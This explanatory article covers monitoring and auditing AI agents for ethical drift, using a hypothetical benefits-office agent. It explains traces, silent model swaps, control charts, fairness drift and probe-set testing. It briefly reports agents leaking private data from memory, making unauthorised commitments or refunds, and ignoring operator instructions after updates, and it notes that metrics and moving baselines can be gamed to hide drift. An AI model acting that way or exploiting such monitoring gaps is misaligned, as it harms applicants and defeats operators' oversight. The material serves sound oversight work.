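# Monitoring and auditing AI systems for ethical drift through past traces and human review

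## What ethical drift is and what a trace records

Ethical drift is a change over time in an AI system's behaviour, away from the ethical standard under which its operator approved it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does, whether or not it built the underlying model. A system that drifts may start to treat some people worse than others, take actions nobody authorised, or break rules it used to follow. It can do so without crashing or showing an error message. Operators look for drift by monitoring, which is continued measurement after the system goes live, and by auditing, which is a structured examination of the system against stated criteria. Both depend on traces, the stored records of what the system did in each case.

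Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can look things up and take actions as well as write) to decide 10,000 requests a week for help with rent, heating and food. During the period the city reviewed before approving the agent, it granted 70% of requests, denied 25% and referred 5% to staff. These rates are the office's baseline, the recorded behaviour with which it compares later behaviour. If denials gradually rise to 27%, another 200 households a week go without help, and somebody has to find out why.

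### The term and its neighbours

Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh (2023) gave an early definition of ethical drift in *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines*. They describe a system trained on ethical principles that "slowly moves away from those principles or values over time" as its developers retrain it on new data or deploy it in new contexts. Detecting this drift is one of several design patterns, or reusable engineering solutions, that they add to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* by Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023). They recommend monitoring continuously to catch changes early, but they don't provide a way to measure drift or a threshold for how much is too much.

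Two parts of that definition fit current systems badly. Most operators now rent a model rather than train one, so the relevant standard is the one the operator set at approval, which the model may never have learned. Drift can also be sudden. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent that learned from its own stored experience stayed safe for dozens of rounds, then its safety collapsed at round 60. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for an even faster change, in a model's ethical risk scores between rounds of a single conversation as a tester adds pressure at each round. That is a real weakness, but the model may already have had it at approval, and an operator needs to know whether behavior changes over weeks and versions.

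Al Harbi and colleagues list data drift, concept drift and model drift under ethical drift. This can be confusing because data drift and concept drift can each happen without any ethical change. To distinguish these terms, let *x* be a request, *y* the correct decision under the benefit rules, and *f(x)* the agent's decision.

- Data drift is a change in the mix of requests, P(*x*). A factory closes, and the office hears from many more people who have just lost a job.
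- Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same request, P(*y* | *x*). The city raises the income limit, and an application that deserved a denial in March deserves a grant in April.
- Loss of accuracy is a fall in the share of cases where *f(x)* = *y*, for whatever reason.

Ethical drift concerns how an AI system treats people, and some of that treatment can't be checked against a correct answer. For example, an agent might start reading applicants' full bank statements when a payslip would be enough, and its accuracy might even improve as a result.

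Unequal treatment is the part of ethical drift that researchers have measured best. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They fitted models to the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients, so the gap between them grew. Updating the model on recent cases improved it for both groups, but the gap remained. The readmission model also got worse overall, but its racial gap held steady. Someone tracking only overall accuracy could not have told which model's racial gap was growing.

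The choice of measure also mattered. Between women and men, the pneumonia model's accuracy gap widened while its gap in calibration (how closely predicted risks match what happens) narrowed. The calibration gap narrowed only because the predictions for men got worse. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and 91% of the cases involved men, so the figures for women are noisy. But the central finding doesn't depend on those details. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that drifts differently across groups, which is one form of ethical drift.

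The benefits office could drift in this way without any change in its weekly totals. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants write in a language other than English. If the denial rate rises from 25% to 34% for them and falls from 25% to 24% for everyone else, there are 340 + 2,160 = 2,500 denials, the same as the baseline.

### How behaviour comes to change

At the office, at least seven different things could lie behind a change in the agent's conduct or its results:

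- A new model version: the provider swaps in a successor that denies any request with a missing payslip, where the old model asked for the payslip.
- Retraining: the office retrains the model on last year's decisions, most of which came from one unusually strict team.
- Edited instructions: a manager adds "be alert to fraud", and denials rise among people with foreign bank accounts.
- Accumulated memory: the agent's notes on past cases lead it to mention one family's illness in a letter to another.
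- Different users: a charity begins to apply on behalf of homeless clients, a group the agent has rarely dealt with, and it handles them badly.
- A changed world: rents jump, and a rule of thumb that used to track hardship stops tracking it.
- A changed standard: the council decides that every denial needs a plain-language reason, and an agent that behaves exactly as before now falls short.

A model version can change without any action by the operator. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that follows an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first for months, then starts occasionally ignoring it after a quiet update by the provider. The change triggers no errors, satisfaction scores decline, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern. Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this drift. In version drift, the provider keeps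 the model but changes how it serves it, for example with a new safety filter or different default settings. In product drift, the provider serves a different model under the same name. Both occur in practice. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it makes infrastructure changes a few times a year that can alter a model's output, and on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated it.

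Memory can also cause drift without any action from the provider. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that agents can drift while their weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same, because what they write into shared memory affects what they do next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a customer-service agent with accumulated experience offers refunds that nobody asked for. In cases like these, the drift builds up through ordinary work, without an attacker.

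Violations can also rise because an agent's circumstances change, even if the agent does not. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001, as the firm neared collapse. Violations such as leaked private information and unauthorised commitments increased over that period, but they also increased for an identical agent with no memory. The trend arose because the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive.

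To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of past interactions and tested each copy on the same requests. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent responded unsafely with memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content matched something retrieved from memory. The share of requests that met these conditions rose as memory grew, both in office assistants with eight memory designs and in agents that work directly with a user's files and credentials. Many of the requests came from a set chosen because it had caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but the share also rose with memory on randomly sampled requests.

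Unlike the other cases, a changed standard involves no change in the agent's behaviour. People disagree about whether this counts as drift and whose standard should apply.

### What a trace has to contain

A trace, which engineers also call a transcript or a log, is the stored record of one run or decision. For the benefits office, a usable trace has seven fields, linked by a case number and a time.

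| Field | Question it answers | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What did the agent have in front of it? | The application, its attachments, and any notes the agent retrieved from memory |
| Instructions | What had the operator told it to do? | The full text of the prompt in force at that moment |
| Model version | Which model answered? | The name the office requested and the name the provider returned |
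| Written reasoning | What did the model write on the way to its decision? | "Income slightly over limit; no dependants listed" |
| Tool calls | What did it look up or change? | A query to the tax register, a letter placed in the queue |
| Output | What did it decide, and in what words? | Denied, with the text of the letter |
| Human action | Did a person confirm, alter or reverse the decision? | A caseworker overturned the denial two days later, with a reason |

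The output field needs more care than it usually gets. Facchini asked models from several providers to decide whether to fund a startup, and how much to invest, while varying only the founders' names and universities. Among the startups it funded, one DeepSeek model gave founders from elite universities €30,435 more on average than other founders. Its successor a year later cut that gap to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded at all grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An office that logs only the size of each award could miss such an increase, so it should store the decision and the amount separately.

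If a trace doesn't record the model version, an operator can establish that behaviour changed but may never learn why. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using the same dated version name both times. The pattern of bias differed between the two runs when nine effects were tested together (p = 0.005), although none of the nine was significant by itself under the strictest test. The 2025 records didn't identify the model that had actually answered, so Facchini couldn't tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or had put another model behind the name.

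The remedy takes little effort. Facchini recommends logging the requested name, the served name and any fingerprint the provider supplies with each response. Al Harbi and colleagues propose a "co-versioning registry", which tracks changes to the system and its datasets together. Neither fully solves the problem. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks, while the served name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each run only once and so could not tell whether the increase was real or noise.

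If a trace doesn't include the agent's instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent is following them. Suppose the agent used to refer incomplete applications to staff and now denies them. If the prompt still reads "refer incomplete applications", the agent is breaking its rules. If a supervisor changed that line last week, the agent is doing as it was told, and the city should talk to the supervisor. Facchini had saved every prompt in both years and could rule out a changed prompt because the two files matched byte for byte. The lack of such a record is most serious when the model and the prompt change together, which *AI Assurance* singles out as the riskiest kind of change. It advises testing each change separately before testing the combination, but an operator who kept neither the old model nor the old prompt can't do that afterwards.

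**When the human override is missing** from the trace, staff can hide the drift by correcting the agent's decisions. If the agent's denials climb from 2,500 a week to 3,200 and caseworkers reverse 700 of them, the letters that go out still amount to 7,000 grants and 2,500 denials, leaving aside the referred cases. A trace that holds only the final outcome would match the baseline until a week when caseworkers are away and fewer denials are reversed. A trace that holds only the agent's output would show that the agent has become harsher, but not how many people were actually refused or whether the reviewers disagree with the agent. Lu and colleagues distinguish the AI user, such as a loan officer who decides with a system's help, from the person whose loan is at stake, and the office needs to know what happened to both.

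Retrieved memory belongs in the input field for a similar reason. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checked the request and the retrieved items before the agent wrote anything. Its recall, the share of real problems it caught, was 0.970 and 0.984 in two tests. Reviewers can run that check on past cases only if the trace includes what the agent retrieved.

### How settled the methods are

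In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops: one with federal staff, one with outside specialists and a larger one with members of NIST's AI Consortium. They found wide agreement that operators should monitor AI systems after release, but also that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent".

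They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

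Ethical drift has no category of its own, so the office's 340 denials could count as a malfunction, a breach of discrimination law or a social harm, depending on who files the report. Three teams might each assume that another was watching. Several of the difficulties that Rao and colleagues collected apply directly to the office. Participants did not know how to set baselines or how large a deviation should prompt action. They reported trouble detecting drift and working with logs scattered across systems, and they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

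This evidence is about what practitioners find hard. It includes no estimate of how often deployed systems drift, and the literature search ended in June 2025, before the experiments described above on memory and on renamed or altered models.

There are five views on what monitoring should mainly rely on. Some people favour statistical alarms, which compare counts of logged decisions with a baseline and trigger an investigation when the counts move further than chance would explain. Others would rather test the system directly, by repeatedly asking it a fixed set of questions (a probe set) and comparing the answers over time. A third group wants AI monitors, models that read the traces and flag those that fit a description of bad behaviour, since no office can pay people to read 10,000 a week. Those who put human judgement first hold that only a person can decide whether a denial was unfair,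 and that automated tools should bring the right cases to that person. Advocates of outside audit doubt that an operator can be trusted to assess its own system, and want independent examiners with access to the system and a legal duty on operators to keep the records.

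## The case for statistical alarms on logged decisions

People who favour statistical alarms point to the number of decisions. The agent at the benefits office makes 10,000 a week, and the traces already record the outcome of each one. Counting those outcomes takes very little effort and covers every applicant. The count is also precise. If the agent's true denial rate stays at 25%, the weekly total of 2,500 denials typically varies by about 43 through chance (one standard error, the square root of 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75). An extra 130 denials would be three standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. A caseworker who read 100 randomly chosen traces a week would face a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, and could easily miss a rise from 25% to 33%.

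Counting also lets the office commit, before the agent goes live, to which rates it will watch and how far each may move. If denials then rise during a budget squeeze, a manager who finds the rise convenient can't decide afterwards that it was normal. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) builds a governance scheme on this idea. A board sets limits on measures such as fairness and the share of decisions that people review, and a breach triggers a response, such as more human review or a return to the previous model version. The response should be no stronger than the breach requires.

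*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical method with three steps: define a score linked to safety or performance, estimate how that score normally behaves, and apply a rule that detects lasting departures from that behavior. The score can come from logged decisions or, as the next section describes, from questions that the operator asks repeatedly.

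### From factories to credit scores

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. An inspector plots a measurement from each sample of a factory's output and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the centre line. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a stable process produces such a point about once in 370 samples. The limits also stop engineers from adjusting a machine in response to noise, which would make its output more variable.

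Ordinary control charts catch large, sudden faults quickly and small, lasting ones slowly. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, describes how Motorola engineers tested the gold wires in pressure sensors by pulling them until they broke. Too many breaks at one spot meant that the bonding machine was using too much energy. On one machine's record, a CUSUM raised the alarm at the 10th sample, and an ordinary chart of counts did so at the 14th.

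Banks took up statistical monitoring for a different reason. They learn too late whether their credit models were right. A bank typically counts a customer as defaulting after three missed payments in 12 months, so it may wait a year to check a prediction. Meanwhile, it checks whether current customers still resemble the ones it used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The benefits office has a similar problem, because an applicant the agent wrongly denies may take months to win an appeal, or may never file one.

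Hospitals have borrowed the factory charts more directly, using them to track surgical deaths. Statisticians have also applied related sequential tests retrospectively to deaths at Bristol's children's heart unit and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor and serial murderer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) extends the approach to health AI, using the period before deployment as the baseline.

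### The population stability index

The banks' usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of new share to old, and then it adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. Identical distributions give an index of 0. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the customary thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25.

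Suppose the office applies this index to its agent's decisions. Grants fall from 70% to 62%, denials rise from 25% to 33%, and referrals stay at 5%.

| Decision | Old share | New share | Change | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.121 | 0.010 |
| Denied | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.08 | +0.278 | 0.022 |
| Referred | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | **0.032** |

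The index is about 0.03, too low to trigger an alarm, even though the agent is denying 800 more people a week, a change of about 18 standard errors. The denial rate would have to rise to 39.5%, or 1,450 extra people a week, for the index to reach 0.1, and to about 48% for it to reach 0.25.

The customary thresholds fail because they ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for how much counts vary by chance. With three categories and 10,000 decisions, chance would push the index above 0.0006 in only one week out of 20. The office's figure is more than 50 times that. In small samples, the thresholds can raise false alarms. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 cases spread over ten categories, with no real change, the index passed 0.25 in 24% of runs. An office that used the same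 thresholds everywhere could miss a large change in its overall decisions while investigating random variation in its smallest groups.

A significance test would fix this, but with enough cases, any real difference becomes statistically significant, however trivial. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank with 100,000 customers, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though the change would matter to hardly anyone at the bank.

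So the office needs to ask whether the change is larger than it will tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues propose setting the largest acceptable shift in any category, then testing whether the data show a larger one. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.1 on an average effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of cases. The office's change scores 0.17, so it would trigger a response. A council could debate a tolerance of 200 extra denials a week more easily than an index of 0.1, which is itself a good reason to prefer limits stated as numbers of people.

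### How a cumulative sum chart works

A change of 18 standard errors is easy to find without subtle statistics, but a slow decline in a smaller sample is harder to detect. Suppose caseworkers audit 400 of the agent's decisions each week and normally find that 2%, or eight, are unjustified denials. If the rate rises to 3%, they will find about 12 a week. The weekly count normally has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a week with 12 isn't unusual. A three-sigma limit (three standard deviations above the baseline) falls at 16.4, so only a week with 17 or more unjustified denials would trigger the alarm.

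A CUSUM instead keeps a running total, which starts at zero. Each week the office does the following:

1. Subtract the baseline of 8 from this week's count.
2. Subtract an allowance, here 2, so that ordinary fluctuations don't pile up.
3. Add the result to last week's total.
4. If the total is negative, reset it to zero, so that good weeks don't build up credit that could hide bad ones later.
5. If the total reaches the limit, here 12, raise the alarm.

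In symbols, S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + X(*t*) − 8 − 2), where X(*t*) is the number of unjustified denials in week *t*. Here is how six weeks might go after the rate rises to 3%:

| Week | Unjustified denials | Count minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | +3 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | +1 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | +5 | 14: alarm |

No single week reached 17, but together they were enough.

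The allowance comes from a formula in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. For counts, the amount to subtract each week is the difference between the bad rate and the acceptable rate, divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Here, (12 − 8) / ln(12/8) is about 9.9, which rounds to 10, or the baseline of 8 plus an allowance of 2. The limit depends on how often the office can tolerate a false alarm. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but delays the detection of a real change.

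If the audited decisions are independent of each other, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Average delay after a rise to 3% | Average time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| A single week with 17 or more | About 10 weeks | About 300 weeks (nearly 6 years) |
| CUSUM with allowance 2 and limit 12 | About 6.5 weeks | About 890 weeks (17 years) |

The weekly false alarm probability is 0.34% for the single-week limit and about 0.11% for the CUSUM. The CUSUM is better on both counts here, but it loses its advantage when the change is large. In the textbook's figures for individual measurements, an ordinary chart takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and a CUSUM takes about 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart takes 2.0 and the CUSUM 2.6. Factories often run both, and an office could do the same at no extra cost.

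The office might also want a more sensitive chart just after its provider releases a new model version. It can get one by starting the running total at half the limit instead of zero. In the textbook's example, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms shrinks only from 465 observations to 430.

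These calculations assume that the office knows its baseline exactly, and it won't. If it estimated the 2% from an audit of 2,000 decisions before approval, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been 2.3% all along. Then the chart would raise a false alarm after about a year and a half, on average, instead of 17 years. The usual remedies are a larger initial audit or a higher limit. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that researchers on concept drift, who also use CUSUMs, rarely discuss how much a process varies when nothing is wrong. An operator who copies a limit from their work may not know how many false alarms to expect.

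The audit also takes much more staff time than counting denials. At ten minutes per decision, 400 decisions take 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time caseworkers. Tracking how often staff overrule the agent in their normal work would take less time, because the traces already record it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) contains a similar proposal for medicine, in which an AI model judges another system's output, clinicians audit some of its judgements, and a chart tracks how often they disagree with it. The clinicians audit a random sample, though, while caseworkers tend to look at decisions that already seem odd. If caseworkers get busier and overrule the agent less often, it will appear to improve even though it hasn't changed.

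### Watching each group separately

A chart of the total can't reveal a change that harms one group while others gain. Basir defines fairness drift for a group *g* as the distance between the system's current outcomes and its baseline outcomes for similar cases in that group:

D(*g*, *t*) = *d*( P*ₜ*(*y* | *x*, *g*), P₀(*y* | *x*, *g*) )

Here P*ₜ* is the distribution of decisions *y* at time *t* for applications with features *x*, P₀ is the baseline distribution, and *d* is a measure of distance, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. An alarm sounds when D exceeds a preset limit.

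The denial rate for the 1,000 applicants who write in a language other than English rose from 25% to 34%. The standard error for a group of that size is 1.4 percentage points, so the rise is more than six standard errors and would show up in the first week. The group's PSI would be only 0.04, which is another reason to drop the customary thresholds. For a group of 40 applicants a week, the same rise would be little more than one standard error, and the office would need a couple of months of data to detect it.

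D measures how far a group has moved from its own starting point, so a group that the agent treated unfairly at approval will have a D of zero for as long as the unfairness remains constant. If the agent becomes harsher to everyone, D rises for every group, even if the gaps between them don't change. The office should therefore chart the gaps as well.

The surgical study by Davis and colleagues shows what can happen when an alarm monitors only the population as a whole. Their models share the structure of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which surgeons have consulted for over ten years, but were not themselves in live use. A drift detector tracked each model's overall calibration. When calibration worsened, a procedure chose whether and how to recalibrate the model on recent cases. This happened twice for the model predicting death, six times for readmission and four times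 for pneumonia.

Without these updates, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The updates brought the gap close to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths, and made no difference for pneumonia. They also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, leaving a larger calibration gap in later years than there would have been without the updates. Because the data included so few women, an alarm based on everyone mostly detected changes in performance for men, and the updates mostly corrected the models for men.

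This is good evidence that an operator can respond correctly to an overall alarm and still make a fairness gap worse. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, since all three models came from one health system. Even there, the researchers could compare only Black and white patients by race, because the other groups were too small to follow every quarter. The benefits office would have the same problem sooner.

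### False alarms from many metrics

Watching ten measures separately for each of 20 groups requires 200 charts. If each chart had the same weekly false alarm rate as the single-week limit above, the office would get about two false alarms every three weeks even when nothing was wrong. If the office used the 5% significance level common in research, it would get ten every week, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

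In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) write that monitoring is relatively easy once someone has chosen a metric, but that monitoring many metrics at once is an unsolved problem. A strict limit on each metric reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real problem.

That trade-off is less severe with a CUSUM than one might expect. If the office raised the limit from 12 to 18 on 200 charts like the one above, it would see roughly one false alarm a year across all of them. The average delay in detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would grow from about 6.5 weeks to 9.5. The extra three weeks would harm people whom the agent wrongly denies, but most offices could justify the delay. However, the example assumes 400 audited decisions a week behind every chart, and few groups would have that many.

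An office should set tight limits on a few important measures, such as denials by language and by disability, and have a person respond promptly when one is crossed. It could review the other measures monthly and treat anything odd as a lead to check on new data. It should choose the important few before seeing any results, since someone who looks through 200 charts for a worrying one will almost always find one.

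Shen and colleagues also note that people may later complain of unfair treatment as members of a group nobody thought to track, such as one defined by a combination of characteristics. The office can then count past decisions about that group only if the traces recorded those characteristics at the time.

### When the applicants change

A statistical alarm can detect a shift in decisions without anyone knowing the right answers, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a shift doesn't establish that performance has got worse. A steady denial rate also doesn't show that nothing has changed, since an agent can keep the same rate while reaching its decisions for different reasons.

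The office's rise in denials from 25% to 33% could have an innocent explanation. Suppose the agent has always denied 20% of complete applications and 45% of incomplete ones. When 20% of applications are incomplete, the overall denial rate is 25%. If a new online form confuses people and the incomplete share rises to 52%, the overall rate becomes 33%. The agent still treats each kind of application as before, so the city should fix the form.

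Charts of surgeons' results handle this with risk adjustment. They compare each result with the one expected for a patient that ill and add up only the differences. In the example, the office would expect 960 denials among 4,800 complete applications and 2,340 among 5,200 incomplete ones. The total of 3,300 equals the number observed, so the adjusted chart would show no change.

Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients considerably alters how often even a risk-adjusted chart raises false alarms. The office would therefore need to recheck its alarm limits when its mix of applicants changes.

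The office could also adjust away the drift it is looking for. If a new model version has started to label more applications "incomplete", a chart that adjusts for completeness will count the extra denials as expected. The safest features to adjust for are ones the agent can't influence, such as household size or whether the applicant attached a payslip.

An alarm, then, is a reason to investigate rather than a verdict on the agent. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that a stability measure can't show why a bank's customers look different. In their example, a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone. Each customer now has one more enquiry on file and appears riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. Two real shifts can also offset each other and leave the average risk unchanged. It therefore makes sense to chart the inputs alongside the decisions, so that investigators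 can see which of them changed.

Sometimes a changed population does break a model. Davis and colleagues report that early in the coronavirus pandemic, a sudden change in patients disrupted a sepsis warning model, which produced 43% more alerts until staff temporarily switched it off. Whether switching a system off is wise depends on what replaces it. If the benefits office stopped its agent after every alarm without enough caseworkers to take over, applicants would wait weeks for rent money, even if a confusing form had caused the alarm.

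### Rare, serious acts

Statistical alarms are weakest at detecting acts that are serious but rare. If the agent started sending applicants' medical details to their landlords four times a month instead of once, the disclosure rate among some 43,000 monthly decisions would rise from about 0.002% to 0.009%. Charts of grants and denials would not change. The weekly audit covers only 4% of decisions, so it would find one of these letters about once every six months.

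A chart that tracked only disclosures would do better, but someone would have to think of disclosures beforehand and have a way to find them. Shen and colleagues point out more generally that every anomaly detector needs a specification of what counts as abnormal, and that an adversary may game metrics it knows about.

An office should not wait for a pattern when one case is bad enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends a review after a single report of serious harm, the return of a known failure, or a chart crossing its threshold. Advocates of statistical alarms can accept this without giving up much, because their method suits harms that are frequent but small in each case, such as unjustified denials. A person reading one trace at a time is least likely to recognise these harms as a trend.

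### Fixed and moving baselines

An office can also keep its own alarm from sounding by updating the baseline. Suppose denials rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, or ten more people each week than the week before. An analyst who compares each week with the average of the previous four will see an excess of about 25 denials every week, roughly half a standard error, which is unlikely to set off an alarm. After 80 weeks the denial rate will have risen eight points to 33%. If the baseline had been fixed when the system was approved, the excess would have reached 130 denials, or three standard errors, by week 13.

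The same thing can happen in larger steps. A CUSUM resets to its initial value after an alarm. If the office can't find a cause and takes the current rate as the new normal, it has accepted the change without deciding to, and doing this a few times can move the standard a long way.

Critics of fixed baselines have a point, because some change is expected. Heating claims rise every winter, rules change, and an agent with memory is supposed to learn. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites work on control charts for groups of agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or because people adapt their inputs to the agents. A chart that compares January with July will raise an alarm every year, and people will start to ignore it. Seasonal adjustment solves part of this problem, at least for a system that has been running for a few years.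 In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, though, the pneumonia model's accuracy varied with the seasons even with the month included as a predictor.

The office can keep both baselines. A moving baseline helps the office spot a sudden failure, such as a bad model update. The approval baseline, adjusted for season and applicant mix, shows how far the agent has drifted in total. If the council raises the income limit, the approval baseline has to change too, but a named person should make the change and record the date and reason, and the old figures should stay on the chart.

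## The case for asking a model the same questions again

The surest way to rule out a change in the applicants is to keep the applications the same. The benefits office could invent 200 applications, test the agent on them before approving it, and repeat the test every week afterwards. If the agent denies 50 of them in March and 66 in June, a rent rise or a confusing form can't explain the difference. The cause must be the model, its instructions, its memory or the way the provider runs it.

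Fixed questions also make the comparison more precise. The denials in two random samples of 200 real applications would typically differ by about nine through chance alone, so a rise of 16 could be chance too. With a probe set, the office compares the agent's earlier and later answers to the same applications. Suppose an unchanged agent, asked twice, switches its answer on about eight of the 200, as often in one direction as the other. The net difference then has a standard error of about three, so 16 extra denials are far more than chance would produce.

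A tester can also create situations that rarely arise, for example by posing as a landlord and asking for an applicant's medical details 300 times in an afternoon. The tester can check for unequal treatment by sending the same application in English and in Spanish, which rules out differences in the applicants' circumstances as an explanation.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The best-known comparison of this kind dates from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. Some of the changes were very large:

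| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. To check whether randomness could explain such differences, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the survey. Between the two runs, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed from the March version to the June version.

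The prime-number result was disputed. The study's first version tested only primes, and GPT-4's score on 500 of them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers instead and found no decline. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), they concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A test made up entirely of primes couldn't distinguish a loss of mathematical ability from a change in the model's usual guess.

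Narayanan and Kapoor's reply in AI Snake Oil, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), draws a broader distinction between capability and behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects how the model responds to a given prompt. Behaviour can therefore change a great deal while capability stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of lost capability, but behaviour had changed on certain prompts, so users needed slightly different prompts to get the same performance.

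The revised study, whose figures appear in the table, used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, so the choice of numbers wasn't the whole explanation. But the revision supports the distinction between capability and behaviour. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March it did so, writing 638 characters on average, but in June it wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the decline came from GPT-4 no longer working through the problem. The code results also reflect a change in behaviour. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

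An audit for ethical drift is concerned with behaviour, because a family wrongly denied help gains nothing from the agent's ability to decide correctly under another prompt. The distinction between behaviour and ability matters more for the repair, since changing the prompt may be enough to restore the old behaviour. The primes example also shows why a probe set needs cases with different correct answers. If all 200 of the office's invented applicants deserved help, an agent that had begun to grant everything would get a perfect score.

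Many individual answers can also change when the total changes little. The June version of GPT-4 scored about four percentage points lower than the earlier version on a US medical licensing exam, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because it corrected some old errors and made new ones. The office should therefore record which applications changed outcome as well as how many.

### Detecting a silent change of model

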